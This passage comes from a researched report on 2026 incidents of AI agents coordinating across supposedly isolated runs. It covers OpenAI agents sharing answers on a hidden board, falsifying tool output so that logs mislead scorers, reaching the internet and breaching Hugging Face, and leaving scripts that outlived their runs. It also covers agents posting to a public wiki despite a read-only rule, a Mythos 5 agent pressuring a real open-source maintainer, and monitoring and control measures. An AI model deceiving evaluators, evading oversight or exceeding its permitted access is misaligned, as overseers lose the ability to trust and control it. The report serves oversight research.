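GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, powering about 5% of the agents. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed. METR also worries that reading so many messages between colluding agents could have made the model more inclined to collude. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check.

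The transcripts were not fully reliable either. METR found clear evidence of falsified entries in 96 of them, about 7%, and expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its search missed some known cases. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small tests like this one. A more ambitious falsification would have been harder to spot, but METR thinks that if any had occurred, it would also have seen some medium-sized cases.

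OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. Both findings could be correct, because if an agent tampers with a tool, an intact log will record the tool's false output. Anyone relying on that log would then be misled about what the agent did. In the cases METR studied, the preparations for the trick remained visible earlier in the transcript, so a monitor that read the whole run might have caught it.

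### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed seven questions with them. This scope excluded the first messages in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's response and its planned remedies. It also excluded three questions that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

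OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed METR to quote thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, down from more than a hundred in METR's private report to the company.

One could object that these terms let a company under investigation decide what the investigators may ask and publish. METR answers that it stands by its conclusions and that OpenAI removed nothing else important to them, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

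That admission is a reason to give METR's praise for OpenAI's openness less weight than its findings about the agents, which rest on a large and well-checked dataset. OpenAI deserves some credit for that dataset, since it supplied more transcripts when METR pointed out the gaps. OpenAI's account of the missed warnings has had no comparable public check. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers, which made it less independent than METR.

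### Stronger isolation and fewer shared services

OpenAI's first steps, on 20 July, were to block ExploitGym from running and cut off outgoing network access from its research sandboxes. It then removed Artifactory from the sandboxes.

OpenAI's 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes more lasting changes. Code written by a model must now run in a stronger sandbox. OpenAI has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and redesigned its network controls so that a single compromised service should not give agents a route to the internet or other internal networks. According to OpenAI's technical report, high-risk runs must take place in virtual machines (simulated computers with their own operating systems). Each sandbox has its own network controls, and a separate set surrounds the larger group of machines.

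Removing shared services does more to prevent coordination than blocking the internet. The agents' main board was inside OpenAI's network and worked without any outside connection. If OpenAI had sealed off the whole network but kept Artifactory, the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face but could still have shared answers.

OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models, because it believes that training with its official messaging tool encouraged agents to use improvised channels too. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main July model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, while more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Counting messages alone would not have revealed this change. OpenAI plans to train agents to be more resistant to messages from unverified channels, which could help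 if a channel between sandboxes stays open.

The August post also announced that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, or training based on rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also found signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy.

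### Monitoring and escalation

OpenAI was already using AI models to monitor other models' written reasoning before July, but not in every run where a model had tools. Its two accounts of the old system do not quite match. According to the August post, monitoring focused on internal use and on reinforcement learning for OpenAI's most advanced models. According to the technical report, it focused on internal coding rather than research workloads. The first messages appeared during training, so if the August description is right, the old monitors may have covered some of the runs in which agents learned to communicate, but not flagged the messages.

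In the new system, classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

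OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a run seems to have violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs.

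This new default could matter more than the speed of the alerts. On 27 June the on-call staff received a genuine alert, traced it to its source and let the evaluation continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the evaluation if OpenAI classed the alert as severe, because they could not have shown that the alert was false.

Speed still matters because the two half-hour targets together give agents up to an hour. A Hugging Face server first disclosed private settings to an agent at 04:38 on 11 July, and credentials from Hugging Face's production systems were on the message board 26 minutes later. A response that met both targets might have come too late to keep those credentials from spreading, but it could have prevented most of what the agents did with them.

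### Would the new monitoring have caught the July attack?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have "paged our security team more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The company's timeline includes multiple points at which a monitor could have raised an alert.

| Event | Time in July (UTC) | Hours before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the public internet | 8th, 00:06 | 77 |
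| First message-board entry since the rebuild | 8th, 16:01 | 61 |
| Agents run code in another company's account on Modal, a cloud provider | 9th, 08:30 | 44 |
| Agents share 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on the board | 10th, 09:41 | 19 |
| A Hugging Face server discloses private settings | 11th, 04:38 | 0 |

The claim is plausible because the monitor would have needed to recognise only one serious violation by 04:38 on 10 July, more than two days after agents first reached the internet. The agents also made little effort to hide their thinking. One reacted to the board with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and OpenAI describes the models' reasoning about deceiving the scorer as highly explicit.

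However, OpenAI has published little evidence for it. The company expanded the monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Its report contains no figures on how many of the July transcripts the system flags or how often it raises false alarms. False alarms are a particular problem in hacking tests, where agents probe systems as part of their assignment. If a monitor wrongly paged staff about one run in 1,000, 20,000 runs would produce 20 false pages, and staff might start to dismiss them. A better test would mix the July transcripts with ordinary ExploitGym runs, fix the monitor's settings in advance and let outsiders count the hits and false alarms.

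The claim also concerns only Hugging Face. A page 25 hours before that breach would fit the claim, but it would have come 19 hours after agents first ran code in the Modal customer's account. And a page stops nothing unless somebody acts on it, as the June alert showed.

### A second pause and a 35-second halt

The stronger isolation OpenAI announced in August did not fully contain its models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, discloses that about a month later the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In June, by contrast, its on-call staff had advised that stopping the work was not required.

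On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for future training, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are harder to make about AI models.

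OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI also has its strongest models attack its own containment to find weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, groups their findings into escaping hardened virtual machines, finding new paths to the internet and communicating across isolated tasks. The last group suggests that agents could still find channels between supposedly separate runs, even after OpenAI had spent months closing them.

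OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company built to stop runs quickly. It tracks research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how the system works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and, if not, refuses. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests, so an agent could not keep running by disabling it.

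The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor has decided to stop the job, and most of the five and a half hours on 19 July passed before that point. A halt also stops the model but not necessarily the programs it has already launched. In July, agents left behind scripts that reported to the board after the agents' runs had ended. On Hugging Face's servers, agents installed a program that checked for new commands every five seconds. Halting every agent would have stopped new commands, but somebody would still have needed to find and remove the program.

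### Whether written reasoning will remain useful

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning works best when the agent writes down its plans. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, has found that this is becoming less dependable. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the full paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

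One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) summarises a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without showing its working. The hardest problems it solved would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest solved by the best earlier model would take the student about 6. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. This would help monitors in long runs like those of July.

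AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the many runs in which the model refused to try. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

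AISI did not measure coordination between agents in these tests, but its results bear on OpenAI's main remedy. The July agents planned their cheating openly and, as far as METR could tell, did not try to manipulate their written reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning, so the agents may not have learned to adjust it for a scorer. A monitor that would have caught those agents could miss later ones that plan the same thing without writing it down. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has acknowledged that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The classifiers that examine internal activity may catch some of what such a monitor misses.

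AISI still considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Coordination is in one respect easier to monitor than an agent's private plans, because agents in separate sandboxes have to leave messages where others can read them. OpenAI could have found the July board by listing the folder names in Artifactory, without reading any agent's reasoning. Recording everything agents write to shared services would therefore be a good second line of defence, but it would work only for services that evaluators know agents can write to, and only if the messages are recognisable as messages.

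### The European Commission's inquiries

Regulators also need to see what the agents did. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds*, written with Cullen O'Keefe, that AI systems people cannot monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not give up the ability to scrutinise their models in exchange for greater capability.

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to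 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is not settled whether these powers extend to a company's internal tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. OpenAI never meant to release the model that powered about 95% of the agents in the July attack, so the argument looks stronger for that model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

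## Two cases on the open internet: a German wiki and the UK's cyber tests

The agents in the ExploitGym tests wrote to one another mainly on a service inside OpenAI's network. In two other cases in 2026, agents in separate runs left messages on public websites. Outside researchers found the first case, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the second in its own tests.

### Pooled answers on a dormant wiki

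On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety nonprofit, and three co-authors announced that they had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on the public internet. Most were on DSE Wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. According to their report on collusion.wiki, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's.

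The agents had to look up facts online within a time limit. They usually faced five questions and did not know the later ones in advance. In one example, an agent believed it had 15 minutes 44 seconds for the first question, followed by a break of 43 minutes 30 seconds in which it could search, think and run experiments. An agent that had already reached the second question could therefore help others a great deal by posting it. On the wiki, agents asked for answers, pooled their results and tried to predict the next questions. OpenAI had allowed them to read the web but not to write to it, so any post broke this restriction, whatever it contained.

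The agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, on DSE Wiki. At first they posted lists of useful links. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, says in his summary of the timeline that a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. Activity surged on 16 June. Agents began to address each other directly and made about 13,000 edits over the following week. They stopped editing abruptly on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

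The agents also adapted to the moderator. On 19 June, one noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ" so it would last longer. Three weeks later, messages on OpenAI's internal board also began with "zz", but for a different purpose. An investigator who saw only the prefixes might have taken them as a sign of contact between the two groups.

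### Evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

An agent's statement about who runs it is weak evidence, because anyone can type one and models can be wrong about their origin. The network addresses add a little evidence. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Azure rents computers to many customers.

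Addresses that the researchers link to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, the day before the agents stopped, and 33 such addresses visited on 26 June. The researchers infer that OpenAI found the board and probably intervened. If they are right, some people at OpenAI already knew that agents were communicating through a public website when the company's on-call staff decided on 27 June to let the ExploitGym evaluation continue.

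Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that OpenAI had since acknowledged the incident, which removes most of the doubt about who ran the agents. She also noted that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting some incidents, but not for this kind.

Von Arx and her co-authors think these agents were probably a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The tasks and dates support this view, since the wiki agents were looking up facts rather than hacking and had almost stopped more than two weeks before the main ExploitGym board began. An OpenAI spokesperson also told Reuters that the two were unrelated. Still, models trained in similar ways may have picked up the same habit, since the first attempt to edit a public wiki came one day before an agent left the first known note in Artifactory.

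The spokesperson added that the wiki would not have belonged in a report on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. This explains why that report omitted the wiki, but not why OpenAI published nothing about it in the ten weeks after the agents stopped. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, criticised OpenAI for not disclosing activity it knew about. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether the case proved the need for mandatory rules. METR's investigation did not cover the main activity on the wiki, which ended four days before the period it examined.

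### What public posts leave out

Public posts show what agents wrote and when. On 20 June, for example, one agent posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another claimed that the method had worked. The posts cannot show whether that claim was true. METR could check such claims against transcripts for the July incident. Von Arx and her co-authors had neither the agents' transcripts nor their reasoning, and they say the reasoning would probably reveal much more about the agents' motives and strategy.

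They also cannot tell how much the cheating helped. To measure that, they would need to know which agents read a posted answer, submitted it and got a higher score as a result. An agent that reads a page without posting leaves no edit, so more agents may have benefited than the posts show.

The number of agents is uncertain. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 self-given names, but an agent can use several names or share one with other agents. Some posts are also permanently lost, because the wiki may not keep old versions of edits of 64 characters or fewer.

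The posts also don't show whether the runs were for training or testing. Ars Technica says they were probably a test of hacking ability, but that fits poorly with a task about looking up facts. The researchers say they don't know, though OpenAI could clarify what the runs were for. The difference matters because sharing answers in a test mainly makes the score unreliable. In training, a model could be rewarded for answers it got from other agents, and might then become more likely to look for shared channels in later runs.

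### How outsiders search for agents

Von Arx and Byrd, one of her co-authors, told Reuters that they found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. Thousands of edits in a week were easy to spot on DSE Wiki, which normally gets two a year, but the same posts might have gone unnoticed on a busy site. The moderator had seen the problem almost three months earlier, but someone who runs a small wiki has little reason to suspect that spam comes from an AI company's internal runs.

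A group of volunteers called Swarmchasers then traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and many lack independent confirmation. The volunteers could read the posts but usually could not tell who was running the agents. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers believed OpenAI had built the agents on several of the newly found sites, but at that point the company had acknowledged only the German wiki, so the other finds are best treated as leads.

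Website owners can see more than volunteers because their server logs also record visits that leave no post. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. In *Wikimedia und OpenAI-Agenten*, Januschewsky (2026) stresses that the foundation discovered this itself rather than hearing it from OpenAI, and says that the incident was not a successful hack.

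Outsiders can find only channels that are public and that nobody has erased. If the agents had used private accounts or disguised their messages as ordinary text, the researchers would probably have found nothing. OpenAI could instead look for channels in its own records of what each run sent to the internet.

### Contact between runs in the UK tests

AISI had complete transcripts when it investigated its own case, and they show that separate runs affected one another. But most of the misconduct came from one agent acting alone.

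The tests used two versions of a simulated computer network called "Doing Life". In the easier version an agent starts inside the network, and in the harder one it first has to break in. An agent succeeds by finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models and lists 19 unsanctioned actions the models took on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

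| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The most serious sequence occurred in a single Mythos 5 run that lasted more than 30 hours. The agent mistook a real open-source project for part of the exercise, tried to insert malicious code into it, and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. At one point, the agent had concluded that GitHub, which hosts the project, was "genuinely real". It still appears to have believed that the developers it targeted were part of the test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

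The contact between runs began with a different agent, which had created a GitHub account and left the access key in a public note as part of its own set-up, according to *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026), a summary of AISI's technical report. Agents in other runs found the key and started using the account. Some thought they had discovered a competitor, and others recognised another copy of themselves. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* describes how they turned a shared code folder into a message board.

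One agent wrote ground rules asking the others not to use up the account's shared allowance of requests, to wait before overwriting the common task file, and to post any solutions for "future" agents. These rules resemble the holds and claims on OpenAI's July board, although the UK group was far smaller. AISI also found public messages in which an agent offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse what it had left behind.

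Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security company Huntress considers this coordination one of the findings to take more seriously, because nobody told the agents to coordinate. He describes it in ITPro's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI tried to dupe devs in social engineering attack* as forward planning, with agents leaving a trail for others they could not have known existed. His description fits the messages to future agents better than the key, which the first agent seems to have left for its own use.

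Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is less surprised by the incident as a whole. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Her objection is a good reply to the idea that the lone agent had "gone rogue", but it explains less well why agents drew up rules for sharing an account.

The contact also makes the comparison between models harder to interpret. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, against 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these runs were not independent. Noqta (2026) reports that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, in which it used a key that another agent had exposed. If the runs had been properly isolated, it would not have found that key and might have taken no unsanctioned actions. Some of the Mythos 5 runs may also have gone wrong only because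 of what an earlier agent had left online. AISI would need to repeat the tests without shared traces to learn how often each model misbehaves by itself.

### Did the agents break a rule?

AISI says it never specifically told the agents not to manipulate people or use the open internet to complete the task. Some prompts also mistakenly ruled out the intended way into the network, so the task looked impossible, much like the unsolvable tasks in ExploitGym. This error can't fully explain why agents overstepped, because they also did so in some runs with correct instructions.

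After reading the prompt, which AISI published, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes rather than broken rules. OpenAI disagrees about its own model. According to AAP, it said that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions used the internet in ways the prompt forbade. According to Chaos Labs, the prompt stated which networks were in and out of scope but not how agents could use the public internet, which may be why people read it differently.

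AISI had meant to assess the agents independently, so the contact between runs was unsanctioned on either reading, but it is harder to call it disobedience. A clearer prompt might have helped with some models and not others, as in the wiki experiment by Tan and colleagues.

### Isolation and detection with an open connection

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do, and agents needed to download tools. Pignati adds that giving agents a fixed set of tools could reveal the intended solution. Willison (2026) was still surprised that such agents ran without any network sandboxing.

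Each agent worked in its own virtual machine, and none tried to break out. The virtual machines protected AISI's internal systems but did not keep the runs apart, because any public site that accepts posts can serve as shared storage. Running the agents one at a time would not have kept them apart either, because the GitHub account remained after the run that created it ended.

Open access also makes coordination harder to detect. In OpenAI's lookup task, any post to a website was a violation, so a monitor could have flagged a post without interpreting it. In AISI's tests, agents were allowed to visit GitHub and their assignment was to hack, so a monitor would have had to judge the purpose of each action.

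AISI's security team raised the alarm on the morning of 28 July, when it saw data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The traffic came from the agent that was attacking the open-source project. AISI discovered the contact between runs afterward, when it reviewed all 122 transcripts, which contained 212,840 messages. If the lone agent had not used Tor, the shared account might have gone unnoticed for longer.

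AISI now plans to require a justification for internet access, control more precisely which sites agents can reach, and monitor runs as they happen. Being able to post matters more for coordination than being able to read, and agents can usually download tools without posting anything. But the German wiki case shows that evaluators need to test a read-only restriction before relying on it.

The institute is also rescanning about 40,000 past runs for similar behaviour. Reviewers could also find contact between those runs by looking for accounts, keys and web addresses that appear in more than one run.

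## Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents

Anthropic has also studied what its Claude models do when they are allowed to cooperate, or when they must share a market or a server, whereas OpenAI and AISI wanted their agents to work alone. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which Anthropic published on 13 August 2026, covers about ten experiments with models from its Sonnet, Opus and Mythos lines. Because Anthropic set up the contact between agents itself, it knew where they could communicate, and in some tests it could remove a channel and see what changed.

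### A bug search with a shared forum

Anthropic usually looks for security flaws by assigning separate agents to separate parts of a program. To test whether cooperation would help, it started 45 agents, each on its own virtual machine and all with the same prompt to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was valid and new.

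The group, running on the model Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents running on the same model found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The group found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents found 3.2, so the group looks three times as productive.

Much of this advantage comes from where the agents looked. Anthropic had told the independent agents to search each project's core directories, while the group could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories. Excluding them cuts the group's rate to about 4.9 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable with the other method. The independent agents found only 21 flaws, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 4.9. The group's adjusted rate still includes the tokens it used outside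 the core directories, so it may somewhat understate the group's performance.

The group found 266 flaws, including 12 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary, but running the independent search as well would have added nine flaws to the group's total.

All 45 agents started with the same prompt, but they built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw. Roles can therefore arise without anybody assigning them, as they did among OpenAI's agents in July. The forum may not have caused the specialisation, since an agent that finds one kind of flaw early might keep looking for that kind even if it worked alone. Anthropic could test this by giving 45 agents the same freedom and budget but no forum.

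In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson interprets the result as roughly a tie after adjusting for token use. He still expects coordination to help more in real attacks, because many agents can act before the defenders respond and an agent that discovers a type of flaw can tell others to check for it. The attack on Hugging Face fits this view, since agents reused and extended methods that others had posted. An evaluator who tests hacking agents one at a time may therefore underestimate what a group can do.

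### Building a game together

An agent that misses a flaw in a bug search does not spoil the others' work, but larger software projects are harder to share because their parts depend on one another. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for people to play on the web. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. One version of the prompt told the agents to form teams, another listed the teams to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive. Which prompt they got made little difference. All the games were bad, because they ran at a speed unsuited to people and had baffling interfaces.

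Anthropic therefore compared how the agents worked, using two measures. One is the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the agents merged into the project.

The other measure is code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, Anthropic calculated how much of the file other agents had written. It then averaged these shares, giving more weight to files the agent had mostly written itself. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, other agents wrote the remaining 10% and 90%, so its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A score of 0 means an agent never touched a file anyone else worked on. A score close to 1 means it mostly made small contributions to other agents' files.

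As the groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, the share of merged pull requests fell, most steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them. These agents worked on the same files, often made conflicting changes, and then abandoned those changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but the typical agent worked almost entirely in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a relatively high level of code sharing, though that level was still low in absolute terms.

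Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview as hardly working together. That seems a little harsh, because human teams also assign files to owners to avoid conflicts, and an agent has to know which files to leave alone. With file ownership, though, there may be no agent responsible for how the parts fit together. Neither measure would reveal this, since a group can merge every change and still produce an unplayable game.

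### CooperBench: two agents against one

The quality of a fantasy game is hard to measure numerically. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) is a benchmark of 652 smaller tasks that a program can score. Each task asks for two new features in a real software library. In one task, the first feature keeps an image editable after the user saves it, and the second makes a backup before overwriting an existing file. Two agents on separate machines get one feature each and can message each other. The researchers then merge their changes and test both features. For comparison, they also have a single agent build both features.

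Agents did much worse in pairs than alone. GPT-5 completed 28% of the tasks as a pair and 48% alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 26% as a pair and 47% alone. The difficulty of the coding does not fully explain this. In a revised version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone. People can split this kind of work successfully. Human pairs solved nine in ten tasks under constraints where agents solved only three in ten.

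In a smaller test with 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent brings another feature that has to work. If agents succeed independently, a 68.6% success rate for two implies that each succeeds about 83% of the time, so four would all succeed about 47% of the time. The actual figure of 30% suggests that the agents also interfered with each other.

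The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but this did not make them significantly more successful. Messages did reduce conflicts between edits, because agents told each other which lines they planned to change. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But changes that merge cleanly can still fail. In one case, the agents agreed exactly who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

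Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand. In 42% of them, the main cause was that one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it had not. In an example from Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an agent warned its partner that copying a section into its own branch would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, and did so. Broken promises accounted for 32% of the failures, and unanswered questions and other communication breakdowns for 26%.

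Some pairs divided up the work well without any prompting. They usually named exact files or line ranges, and both agents confirmed the split. Khatua and colleagues found this only rarely, but it suggests that even these older models could sometimes coordinate.

### What has changed since January

Later tests suggest that stronger models and better organisation can close some of the gap. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to organise agents on CooperBench. After repeated problems, their own system, Relic, lets agents propose rules, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface. Software then enforces the rules the agents adopt.

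*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder benchmark called ParallACT in November. In its scenario, two developers who are unaware of each other send their agents to change the same code. In complementary tasks, the two changes must work together. In contradictory tasks, the two requests require different changes to the same lines, although a careful programmer could satisfy both.

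| Test and model | One agent | Two agents working at once | With more structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperBench, GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | – |
| CooperBench, GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 50.5% | 61.8% (a lead agent combines the work) |
| CooperBench, 47 tasks, Opus 4.6 | 55% | 28% | 60% (enforced rules) |
| ParallACT, complementary, Opus 4.8 | 86% | 57% | 77% (agents take turns) |
| ParallACT, contradictory, Opus 4.8 | 62% | 16% | 54% (agents take turns) |

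The gap between one agent and two was 20 percentage points for GPT-5 and 5 for GPT-5.5. The newer model may not account for all of the improvement, because its agents could also exchange code through Git, a tool for tracking and combining changes. Exchanging code also led to a new kind of failure. According to the benchmark's own report, CooperBench (2026), the agents sometimes copied each other's work until both had the code for one feature and had lost the other. Adding a lead agent helped, but most of the remaining failures came from the lead combining the work badly.

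Flaws in the benchmark also caused some of the January failures. Du and colleagues judged 183 of the 652 tasks faulty because the hidden tests required things that the instructions omitted or left open. One test accepted only the error message "Editing failed", which no agent could have known. Without the faulty tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.3% alone, 59.1% as a pair and 74.4% with a lead. The January scores were too low, but pairs still did worse than one agent.

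Du and colleagues found the faults while testing their own system, and removing them improved its standing. On the tasks that every system had scores for, Relic went from half a point behind the team with a lead agent to almost five points ahead of it. The comparison on 47 tasks, where every agent ran on Opus 4.6, is more informative about what rules can do. Relic's pairs completed 28 tasks, a single agent completed 26 and ordinary pairs completed 13. The two-task advantage over the single agent means little, but the improvement over ordinary pairs is substantial.

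On ParallACT, a message channel raised success only from 16% to 20% on contradictory tasks and from 57% to 63% on complementary ones. When the researchers also gave each agent its partner's full instructions, success reached 56% and 83%, close to a single agent's results. So the agents mostly lacked information they could have asked each other for. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents with a channel usually discussed the right topics but often read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out.

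Opus 4.8 avoided conflicts in the game experiment by keeping its agents in separate files, but it struggles in ParallACT, which removes that option.

An agent's skill at working alone is a poor guide to how well it coordinates. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in a survival game where some jobs require two or more agents to act together. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary tasks but only 4.2% for coordinated ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly better on ordinary tasks, at 13.8%, but much better on coordinated ones, at 17.5%. Communication made a large difference to coordination, unlike in CooperBench.

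These results offer little reassurance about unsanctioned coordination. Two agents building parts of one program have to agree on almost every detail, because a single mismatch can break the program, but agents cheating on a test may need only one useful message. On OpenAI's July board, for example, an agent could ignore thousands of posts and still benefit from the one that explained how to calculate the flags.

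### When many agents make the same choice

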